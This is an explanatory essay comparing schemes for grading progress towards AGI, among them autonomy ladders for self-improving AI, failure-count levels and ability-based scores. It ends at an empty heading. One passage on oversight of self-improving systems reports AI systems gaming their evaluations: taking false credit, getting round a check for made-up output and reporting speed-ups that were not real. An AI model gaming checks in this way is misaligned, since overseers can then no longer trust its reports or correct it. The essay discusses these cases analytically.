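If engineers ask the agent to replace one learning algorithm with another and it writes the code, it is at Level 1. If it discovers on its own that training is unstable and decides what to change, it is at Level 2. If it notices that most of the training problems are too easy and rewrites the program to generate harder ones, it is at Level 3, because it has chosen its own experience.

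Whether the agent has also reached Level 5 depends on what counts as the improvement process. In a loose sense, it has changed how improvement happens, because its new training code will shape the next model. But if engineers wrote the routine that sets when the agent looks for problems, how it tests a change and when it accepts one, and the agent hasn't altered that routine, then it has changed B but not U in the formal definition. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats systems whose rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely fixed as precursors to recursive self-improvement. By that reading, this agent is at Level 3. It would reach structural Level 5 if it rewrote the routine, perhaps to run many trials that use little compute before one that uses a lot, and its successor then used the new routine to find further changes.

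To establish effective Level 5, the company would have to compare the agent's old and new improvement routines on the same starting model, with the same computing budget and with tests new to both. Suppose the old routine raised a model's score from 40 to 46, and the new one then raised it from 46 to 50. These scores don't show which routine is better, because the new one started from a stronger model. If both are rerun from the original model and the old one again reaches 46 while the new one reaches 49, the agent has become better at improving models. If the new one reaches only 45, the agent has made its improvement process worse, even though its latest model is the best so far.

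At least one outside team has graded its own work in this way. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an AI "author" writes a package of skills for agents that act in physical or simulated environments, then improves it over successive versions based on how it performs. The team claims the first three of Duan and colleagues' kinds of control, over execution, strategy and experience, but not the last, because the AI author's weights, prompts, tools and diagnostic methods never change.

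### Where do the systems of 2026 stand?

Duan and colleagues sorted 491 research papers by level. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) reports that 75.4% (about 370) were at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29) were at Level 5, the top level. If every paper received a level, about 92 were at Levels 3 and 4.

These figures count published research, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest systems do. A small experiment in which an agent rewrites its own search procedure counts as much as a method that trains a leading model, and work that companies keep private isn't counted. The 29 papers at Level 5 are not evidence that 29 systems have started an intelligence explosion, because sustaining gains over successive generations of models remains an open problem. 虎嗅's summary of the 爱范儿 article puts most current work at Levels 2 and 3, one level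 higher than the paper's own count suggests. Levels 1 and 2 are easy to confuse, because an agent that follows engineers' instructions still makes many small choices.

The best public experiment is AIDE², which the start-up Weco released in July 2026. One agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code without supervision, and the result beat a version that human engineers had been tuning for two years. Zhao Zhimin (2026) writes in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* that the run produced seven successive improvements and that the gains carried over to tasks the agent had not seen. But nobody has shown that the improved agent is better than the original at improving another agent. Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE² on its own scale, but an agent that finds its own changes would be at least Level 2 on Duan and colleagues' ladder.

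Zhao Zhimin also describes AI4AI-Bench, a test in which most agents asked to improve an AI system did not change the core learning algorithm. As of 24 November, 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 found that people still set the goals, tests and budgets in the published work, while AI did much of the labour in between.

### What the ladder leaves out

The ladder ranks systems only by how much they control their own improvement. A program that redesigns how it learns to play draughts could be at Level 5 even if it can't read a sentence, while a model that outperforms most people at most tasks is at Level 1 if engineers plan all its upgrades. On DeepMind's ladder, the model might well count as AGI, but the draughts program would not. Duan and colleagues were not trying to measure breadth, but anyone who uses their levels as steps to AGI has to assume that a system in control of its own improvement will become general,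 which the draughts example gives reason to doubt.

The levels also don't measure skill at AI research. OpenAI measures this separately with its RSI Index, which covers work such as debugging research systems, speeding up training and running experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July 2026, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. A model could score 100% and still be at Level 1 if people chose every experiment. One weakness of the index is that OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or how it weights them.

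A more damaging objection is that handing decisions to an AI may not improve anything. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns against treating autonomy and recursion as one score, and grades the evidence instead. At the lowest level, L0, a system adapts during one attempt and then loses what it learned. At L1 it keeps the gain, and at L2 it passes on changes to its own improvement process. L3 requires a controlled comparison showing that the changed process produces larger gains. On this scale, a robot that needs a lot of human help can outrank an autonomous simulated agent if such a comparison exists only for the robot.

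Duan and colleagues answer part of this objection with their distinction between structural and effective Level 5, but it seems to help only at the top level. An agent that chooses its own training data badly would apparently still be at Level 3, above a Level 1 system that follows instructions and gets better every month. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) builds evidence into its six-level ladder for robots, so a robot can't reach the top without controlled evidence that its improvement is becoming more effective. This makes the top level harder to claim, but a robot can then miss it because it has either too little autonomy or too little evidence. Reporting autonomy and evidence separately would be clearer.

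The order of the levels is also questionable. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, keeps an archive of agents that have modified their own code. It does not change the underlying language model's weights, and people choose the programming tasks it uses to test the agents. Such a system can alter the machinery that produces later versions without first controlling what it learns from or how it adapts after release. Levels 3 and 4 therefore look more like separate kinds of control than steps towards Level 5. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) avoids the problem by classifying systems on two axes, what they improve and how much of the loop runs without people.

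A single level also doesn't show how much AI's independence can vary between tasks in one project. The developers of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, used a different five-level scale to rate how independently AI had worked on each part of their research. They rated running experiments and deploying the model at level 4. The lowest rating, level 2, went to designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithms, the two tasks closest to redesigning the model itself. They concluded that autonomy is better described task by task. Their top level also requires AI to identify research objectives, whereas an AI can reach Duan and colleagues' Level 5 with objectives that people set.

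### Who can stop a Level 5 system?

Even at Level 5, Duan and colleagues allow people to set the objectives, protect the evaluations, control access to resources and veto releases. A Level 5 system could therefore still need human permission to build its successor. But the level does not show whether anyone has kept these powers. Two systems could both be at Level 5 even if people could veto the successors of only one.

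Protecting the evaluations may be the hardest of the four, because a system that keeps whatever raises its score will also keep ways of cheating. EURISKO, a self-improving program from 1981, learned to take false credit for useful discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine found a way around a check for made-up output, and AIDE² reported speed-ups that weren't real. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, hidden tests and private scoring work better than instructions not to cheat. They work only as long as the system can't reach them, so a developer who hands over the improvement process at Level 5 has to keep the scoring outside that process.

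This danger matters for coding, which the paper and Zhipu both describe as the clearest route to self-improvement because feedback is faster and less expensive than in robotics, science or medicine. Fast feedback speeds up cheating as well as real improvement, and a program can pass its tests without the system getting any better.

The large American developers base their safety rules on other measures. OpenAI's framework puts fully automated AI research at its "Critical" threshold, and the company says it would halt further development at that point until it had defined suitable safeguards. One sign of reaching the threshold is a sustained pace at which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold covers AI replacing its whole research workforce at a competitive cost, or a sharp acceleration of development. Google DeepMind's covers AI fully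 automating a team that works on AI capabilities. The Rundown AI notes that these frameworks assess the speed, scale and risks of automated research, while the Chinese ladder measures control.

A system's level doesn't always match how much it would concern the companies. If engineers designed every upgrade but AI carried them out so quickly that ten months of progress took two, the system would be at Level 1 and would still show OpenAI's warning sign. The engineers would nominally be in charge of each change but would have only a fifth of the time to review it. The self-redesigning draughts program is at Level 5 but wouldn't concern any of the three companies.

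## Can a level be calculated from how often a system fails?

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on how many attempts an AI system needs to find a correct answer. A system that improves itself without human help needs correct answers to learn from, and it can find them alone only if that takes a manageable number of attempts. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University, call their test the Survival Game, because a species facing a new threat survives only if one of its members finds a solution before they have all failed.

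The test counts X, the number of failed attempts before a correct one. X varies from problem to problem, so a system's level depends on both the expectation, E(X), which is the average number of failures, and the variance, Var(X), which measures how widely X varies around that average.

| Level | E(X) | Var(X) | What it is supposed to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Infinite | Infinite | Trial and error is hopeless without outside help |
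| Capable | Finite | Infinite | The system can solve the task but is too unpredictable to leave alone |
| Autonomous | Finite | Finite | The system finds solutions reliably and can work unsupervised |

No real system fails infinitely often, so Zhan and colleagues treat a number of failures as infinite when it approaches the number of attempts needed to try every possibility, as a monkey at a keyboard would have to do to type Shakespeare's works. They would call a system AGI only if it reached the Autonomous level on at least every basic human task, so its lowest score determines its overall level. The requirement for finite variance also penalises uneven performance, as the Beijing standard does.

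### Why the exponent decides the level

Zhan and colleagues compare the distribution of failures with a power law, in which the probability of x failures is

P(X = x) = C / x^α

Here, α is the exponent, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger α means that long runs of failure are rarer. If x starts at 1, then

E(X) = C × Σ 1/x^(α−1)

E(X²) = C × Σ 1/x^(α−2)

A sum of 1/x^s over all whole numbers is finite only when s is above 1. The expectation is therefore finite only when α is above 2. The variance equals E(X²) − E(X)², so it is finite only when α is above 3.

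When α is 1.5, problems that take 100 to 999 failures are about a third as common as problems that take 10 to 99, but each involves about ten times as many failures, so together they add about three times as much to the average. Problems that take 1,000 to 9,999 failures add about three times as much again, and the average never settles. When α is 2.5, each group is only about a thirtieth as common as the one before and adds less to the average, so the average settles. The variance still grows without limit, because it depends on the square of the number of failures, and each problem therefore counts about a hundred times as much as one in the group before. When α is 3.5, long runs of failure are rare enough for both the average and the variance to settle.

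The table shows how much of each quantity comes from problems with up to a given number of failures.

| α | Quantity | Up to 100 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 1,000,000 | No limit | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | E(X) | 7.1 | 76 | 765 | Infinite | Limited |
| 2.5 | E(X) | 1.80 | 1.93 | 1.95 | 1.95 | Capable |
| 2.5 | E(X²) | 13.9 | 148 | 1,490 | Infinite | Capable |
| 3.5 | E(X) | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | Autonomous |
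| 3.5 | E(X²) | 2.14 | 2.30 | 2.32 | 2.32 | Autonomous |

The level depends only on the tail of the failure distribution, which can produce strange rankings. A system that solves 99% of problems on the first try is rated Limited if its failures on the other 1% follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5. A system that fails exactly 50 times on every problem is rated Autonomous, because its average number of failures is finite and the variance is zero.

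### What the tests found

Zhan and colleagues usually counted failures from a system's scores for possible answers, rather than from repeated attempts. An image classifier scores every possible label, so they ranked the labels by score and counted those above the correct one. A classifier that ranks "wolf" and "fox" above the correct "dog" has failed twice. For language models, they supplied a question and the first part of a human answer, then counted the words that the model scored above the human's next word.

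| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | Three simple classifiers | Limited, Capable and close to Autonomous |
| Vision | Labelling photographs, matching pictures to descriptions | Limited |
| Text search | Wikipedia, web searches, finance, online forums | Limited, but close to Capable on Wikipedia |
| Recommendation | Cosmetics, films, games, books, music, places | Limited, with exponents below 1 |
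| Coding | Three sets of beginners' problems | Limited, but close to Capable |
| Mathematics | Primary school problems | Limited, and far from Capable |
| Mathematics | Competition problems | Limited, but close to Capable |
| Answering questions | Multiple choice and short factual answers | Limited |
| Writing | Seven subject areas and nine languages | Limited |

The language models included the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally had higher exponents, although the gains tended to shrink as size increased. The digit classifiers also ranked in a sensible order. The one that reached the edge of the Autonomous level was a convolutional network, a design suited to images.

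The mathematics results are much less convincing. Zhan and colleagues concluded that language models could hardly add and subtract but were relatively strong at competition problems. But in *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models of a similar generation on GSM8K, one of the same sets of school problems. The model with 8 billion parameters solved 81% at the first attempt, and the model with 70 billion solved 93%. The most likely explanation is that the Survival Game scored the final number straight after the question, so the model could not write out its working first. In the competition problems, the human answer contained the working, and the model only had to continue it one word at a time.

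Writing poses a different problem because there are many good ways to continue a sentence. If the human wrote "car" and the model produced "vehicle", the test records a failure. Zhan and colleagues prove that counting failures until a system produces one particular answer gives an upper bound on its failures before any correct answer. A low bound is enough to show that a system is good, since the true number of failures can't be higher, but a high bound doesn't show that a system is Limited, because the bound can be infinite even when the true average is small.

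### Can a finite test show an infinite average?

Any finite set of results has a finite average, so an infinite average can only come from extending a fitted curve beyond the data. For their detailed analysis of language models, Zhan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the distribution on logarithmic scales, using only failure counts from 10 to 100, and took its slope as the exponent. The line fitted that range almost perfectly, but the distribution curved below 10 and the points were scattered above 100. Whether the average is infinite depends entirely on the distribution far above 100.

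On some of the tasks, the average number of failures can't be infinite. A digit classifier has ten labels, so it can fail at most nine times, and random guessing would average 4.5 failures. The exponents below 1 for recommendation can't apply to an endless tail either, because the probabilities would add up to infinity instead of 1. A level is better understood as a description of how quickly failures become rarer within the measured range.

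Measurements of actual repeated attempts give firmer evidence that the tails are long. Meir and colleagues measured the share of programming problems that a model had still not solved after k attempts, using automatic tests to check each answer. For the smaller Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that Zhan and colleagues also used, the share fell roughly as 1/k^0.34. The probability of first succeeding on the kth attempt falls faster by one power of k, so the exponent on the Survival Game's scale is 1.34. For a coding agent working on real software issues, the exponent was 1.12. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted several models' results in mathematics and coding with a value equivalent to about 1.35. All three exponents would correspond to the Limited level.

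Zhan and colleagues attribute the long tails to what they call criticality, where a small change to a question can completely change its answer. They compare this to a sandpile, where one more grain may do nothing or start an avalanche. Avalanche sizes follow a power law in their simulations, and they infer that AI systems memorise answers and search near them without understanding the task.

A simpler explanation comes from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* If a model has a probability p of solving a problem at each independent attempt, the probability that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. A power law appears only when someone averages over many problems, a few of which have a p close to zero. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved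 after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

The share is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. This gives an exponent of 2, so the model is Limited, even though it would eventually solve every problem and has a finite average and variance on each one. The calculation requires only that some problems are much harder than others, and does not depend on sandpiles or memorisation.

So the level also depends on which problems the examiner includes. On a fixed list of problems, a model that has some chance of solving each one has a finite average and variance, and is strictly speaking Autonomous. If it has no chance on even one problem, its average is infinite and it is Limited. If attempts are independent, it can never be Capable. An examiner can't easily tell which case applies because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, very small probabilities can't be measured with a limited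 number of attempts. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem has about a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, which would make it indistinguishable from a model with no chance at all.

### A model with 10²⁶ parameters

Zhan and colleagues plotted the exponent against model size for the Qwen2.5 family and extended the line until it reached 3, the threshold for the Autonomous level. They then estimated how long it would be before hardware could support a model of that size, assuming that developers could already train a model with a trillion parameters and that this limit would double every 18 months.

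| Task | Parameters needed | Estimated wait from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law and coding | 10¹⁸ | 30 years |
| Factual questions, patents, academic papers | 10²¹ | 40 years |
| Predicting general text from the internet | 10²⁶ | 70 years |

Just loading the largest model would take 5 × 10¹⁵ NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about 40 million times Apple's market value in February 2025.

The 10²⁶ figure is extremely sensitive to the slope of the line. The Qwen models span about two orders of magnitude in size (a 144-fold range), and the line extends another 15 beyond them. If the line were a fifth steeper beyond the 72-billion-parameter model, the figure would fall to about 3 × 10²³, more than 300 times smaller. The figure could also be too low, because on some tasks the exponents of the larger models already fell below a straight line. Zhan and colleagues kept the line on the optimistic assumption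 that better training would make up the difference.

Under that assumption, size is not the only way to improve. Zhan and colleagues also noticed that newer models tended to do better than older ones, but their forecast has no term for better training or for letting a model reason before it answers. Later results suggest that both matter a lot. In Meir and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, solved almost all of HumanEval within a few attempts per problem. The forecast requires a model about 50 million times larger for coding. In mathematics, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than two years into the 30-year wait, while the models Alibaba plans to build next, with up to 10 trillion parameters, would still be 100,000 times too small according to the forecast.

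Neither result proves that a system has reached the Autonomous level. A few very hard problems could still give gpt-oss-20b a long tail, and one proof doesn't show how many attempts failed on other problems. Nobody seems to have repeated the Survival Game with the models of late 2026, so their exponents are unknown. But the forecast was meant to show how far AI was from dependable work in these fields, and model size has turned out to be a poor guide to that.

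### Failures that cost more, or go unnoticed

The Survival Game counts every failure equally, whether a search engine lists an irrelevant page or a medical system recommends a fatal dose. A system that always fails three times before succeeding would reach the Autonomous level, even though it would not be safe to let it perform surgery unsupervised.

An infinite average number of attempts can also be harmless if the system can switch to another problem. Meir and colleagues compared two ways of spending a fixed number of attempts. A model can work on each problem until it solves it, and may get stuck on a very hard one, or it can try each problem once, drop the ones it solves and repeat with the rest. They calculated from a coding agent's recorded results on 266 software issues that solving 10% of the issues would take 6,448 attempts by the first method and 182 by the second. They also proved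 that, with a large enough supply of problems, the second method always makes the average number of attempts per solved problem finite.

Zhan and colleagues link the Autonomous level to self-improvement. They argue that a system below that level can hardly generate its own training data, because finding correct answers takes too many attempts. But a developer can collect answers to the problems a model does solve and skip the rest, which weakens the link. Skipping doesn't help someone who needs the answer to one particular problem, though, such as a patient waiting for a diagnosis.

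Trial and error also depends on knowing when an attempt has failed. The Survival Game's examiner has the right answer, but a system in real use may not. Meir and colleagues simulated a faulty checker that accepted a quarter of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones. With a perfect checker and an average budget of five attempts per question, the smaller Llama model answered 87% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. With the faulty checker it answered 63% correctly, and raising the budget from three attempts per question to five made no difference, because the checker had already accepted wrong answers to the remaining questions.

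For work that allows no second attempt, the length of task a system can complete without failing is a more useful measure than the number of retries it needs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models an agent as having a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Its chance of success therefore halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Someone would still have to choose the required success rate, which would differ between surgery and web search.

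## What do academic schemes based on human abilities and generalisation measure?

The most detailed academic definition of AGI borrows methods from psychologists, who have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", whereas the Tong Test compares AI with a child. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. They score each AI system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI, and name no levels in between.

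### Ten domains from a theory of human ability

The scheme adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Researchers built the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. If people who can repeat digits backwards also tend to be good at keeping track of several instructions, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory, which most major IQ tests now follow, has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, about 16 broad abilities in the middle and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

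Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. They left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of a system's limbs and sensors. The table shows their scores out of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
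| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out what a shopper knows about a sealed can | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the subject of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
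| Vision | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Decide whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained 13 of its 30 extra points in mathematics and reasoning and 10 in vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. It still earned none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, which count towards memory retrieval. It was fast at reading, writing and arithmetic, but scored nothing on the other seven speed tests, such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer.

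Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but don't provide a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders can give the same system different totals.

The domains also overlap. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the definition's co-authors, reports that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they read a description of each puzzle instead of looking at it. Poor perception can therefore lower a model's scores for reasoning as well as vision, and probably for working memory and speed too, since both include visual tasks. This means that weighting the ten domains equally does not give ten separate abilities equal influence on the total score.

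### How a score of 90% can hide a total failure

Suppose an accounting firm tries out two AI assistants. The first scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage, and the second scores 90% in all ten, so both have an AGI score of 90%. The firm teaches them its rules for invoices. The next day, the second assistant applies the rules with a few mistakes, while the first has to learn them again, as it will every day after that.

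Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn against relying on the total. They compare intelligence to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, and recommend reporting all ten scores. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages,

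M_p = ((1/n) × Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

where s_i is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains and p determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise weak domains more heavily. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, for which one multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati's index is the mean of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

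Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, arguing that a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. His illustrative alternative weights depend mainly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

The table compares the results. The figures for the two assistants, and for GPT-4 and GPT-5 under Reynolds' weights, are new calculations from the published formulas and scores.

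| Rule | No memory storage, otherwise perfect | 90% in every domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90 | 90 | 27 | 57 |
| Reynolds' weights | 93 | 90 | 30 | 64 |
| Fourati's index | 38 | 90 | 7 | 24 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Reynolds' weights make the problem he describes slightly worse. They give memory storage only 7%, so the assistant that forgets everything now scores higher than the one that remembers. No set of weights can solve this unless it gives memory a very large share, because other abilities can still compensate for poor memory in a weighted average.

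Fourati's index separates the two assistants, but it depends on an arbitrary choice. He replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of the true 0%. Replacing the zeros with 1% would have given 39%. He also notes that GPT-5's index is close to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of reasoning puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a reasoning test can't be used to decide how much a memory failure should count.

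The choice of domains can affect a system's score even more than the weights do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability. A system with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50% on that scheme, but could reach 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

### Does a theory of people fit machines?

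CHC theory describes how abilities vary from person to person, and the same patterns may not hold in AI. Raymond Cattell, one of its founders, proposed that reasoning ability helps people acquire knowledge, an idea that Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) use in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Wide general knowledge is therefore some evidence that a person reasons well. The same inference would have failed for GPT-4, which scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning.

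Language is another example. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still do mathematics, but Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. These differences mean that the theory's success with people is not evidence that the ten domains cover everything a machine needs. The ten scores can still be useful, since a firm may want to know whether a system can remember its customers, regardless of the system's internal structure.

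In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) say that current training and testing methods may produce achievement or expertise in machines rather than intelligence. For example, a pupil who has memorised the answers to an IQ test gets a high score, but that score is weak evidence of how well the pupil would handle new problems. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against memorised answers by telling graders to rephrase questions or use similar ones.

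The definition also leaves out acting on one's own initiative, and as Aguilera Briones points out, it doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a prompt before showing each ability. The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* illustrates why this might matter. It describes a model that made a requested change and said the change was a bad idea only when asked afterwards. A model could have the knowledge to object and still not do so. The scheme also leaves out values, apart from related skills such as understanding what other people believe.

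It is also hard to say how far GPT-5's 57% is below an ordinary educated person's score, because there is no overall score from a sample of adults. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not someone who merely has a degree, and few graduates would get full marks for calculus, art history and musical judgement.

### What would a model of 2026 score?

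In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no score for a later model seems to be available. Scores on other tests cannot replace the missing ones. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so even a system that proves famous open theorems would gain no points there. Perfect reasoning would have added 3 points to GPT-5's total, and the other 40 missing points were mostly for memory, perception and speed.

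The 10 points for memory storage are the hardest to estimate. An agent that writes a shopping list to a file and reads it the next day can answer one of the scheme's sample questions, which asks for a reminder of the list, but Hendrycks and colleagues might not count this as memory. They call workarounds that hide a weakness "capability contortions", and their examples include keeping months of conversation in a model's working memory and retrieving facts from an outside database. They suggest that real long-term memory might require a part of the model that keeps adjusting to its experiences. According to Aguilera Briones, the definition leaves the conditions for memory tests, among other choices, to the examiner. Two graders could therefore disagree by up to 10 points about the same agent.

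Reynolds proposes testing again after a delay without outside aids. He also suggests an index of how well the pattern of scores survives a change in conditions. It uses the correlation r between the old scores and the new ones,

stability = (1 + r) / 2

where r is an average if there are several retests. However, if every score fell by half, r would still be 1 and the index would report perfect stability. An examiner would need to report the size of the fall as well.

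In October 2025, Khoja put the probability that a company would release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later wrote, in a note to readers of his article with Hiscott, that newer models had made him more confident. The 95% threshold is safer than 90% because a system that passes it must have at least half the points in every domain. Khoja and Hiscott thought memory storage needed a breakthrough as big as the first reasoning models, while the other gaps needed only ordinary engineering. The blog post *Continual Learning* draws the opposite conclusion from the same zero score for memory storage, arguing that the lack of continual learning makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive.

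### Search engines and six-year-olds

Chinese researchers had compared machines with people on a common set of questions a decade earlier. Feng Liu and Yong Shi, who directed a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, treated intelligence as the ability to take in, store, create and express knowledge. Their question bank, described in *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (2015), had 600 questions in 15 categories. Tasks included naming the world's longest river, writing a story from four keywords and drawing a rectangle. Each system answered four questions per category, worth 25 points each, and scored zero on any question it could not accept or took more than three minutes to answer.

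*Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (2015) reports results for search engines from many countries and for 20 children. The Korean search engine Naver got full marks in three categories and zero in ten. In Liu, Shi and Liu's *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Google scored 47.28 and Baidu 32.92, while a six-year-old scored 55.5. These scores are more like school marks than IQs, which compare a person with others of the same age.

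The 2017 paper also divides systems into seven grades by whether they can exchange information with people, add to their knowledge, share it over a network and create new knowledge. It puts AlphaGo, which had beaten the world's best Go players, in the third grade, below people. The grades therefore rank systems by how they handle knowledge rather than how well they perform. They leave out physical action and values. A search engine could lose many marks for lacking a microphone or a drawing tool. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Liu and Shi gave overall scores for people.

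### Degrees of generalisation

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can give a system that skill through built-in knowledge or more training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it had. He also described several degrees of generalisation.

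| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations its programmer has covered | A noughts-and-crosses program that lists every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind | An image classifier given new photographs of dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide class of tasks | A robot that makes coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | New kinds of task that resemble earlier ones only in the abstract | A person learning an unfamiliar trade |

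Chollet also mentioned a universal degree, which would extend beyond the tasks that matter to people. His degrees rank how unfamiliar a situation can be to the developer as well as the system. They don't measure how well the system eventually performs, and the boundary between broad and extreme is a matter of judgement.

Chollet's ARC tests, including ARC-AGI-3, apply this approach. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning helped most at the "low" reasoning setting, where it raised the score from 17.5% to 98%.

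These results are strong evidence of broad generalisation. They do not establish extreme generalisation, because all of the environments belong to one family of puzzles. ARC Prize also warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. A count of actions also leaves out everything a model learned in training. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the entire internet. Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles do not address that complaint about efficiency.

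### Stages between narrow AI and AGI

*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), by Feng and colleagues, defines three levels of AGI. Level 1, "Embryonic" AGI, matches or outperforms people on particular benchmarks, and Feng and colleagues thought that systems at the time already did this. A Level 2 system can replace people in many real tasks, but people still have to build it. Level 3, "Ultimate" AGI, far exceeds human ability and needs no human involvement in its own development.

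The lower levels of this scheme depend on what a system can do, and the top level also requires independence from its developers. A system that outperformed everyone but relied on human engineers would stay at Level 2. The lowest level is very easy to reach, since a chess program qualifies by beating people at a specific task. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are abstract and illustrate them with example systems, but they set no pass marks.

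Zhou Bowen, of Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the stages of narrow, broad and general AI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which he co-wrote, places language models somewhere between broad AI and AGI but describes their exact stage as hard to determine. The paper adds a "broad" column to DeepMind's ladder, between narrow and general. It proposes reaching AGI through "specialised generalists", which are better than human experts in at least one field and keep their general abilities. It defines three stages by how many skills reach expert level and how well the system does at general tasks.

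A model that diagnoses rare diseases better than specialists and can also write a letter fits this description, while AlphaFold does not, because it only predicts protein shapes. The scheme captures a combination of abilities that an average score might hide. It ranks performance and leaves out values, and its stages depend on how an examiner counts skills. One medical model could have hundreds of skills if diagnosing each disease counts as a separate one.

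### A work trial instead of a score

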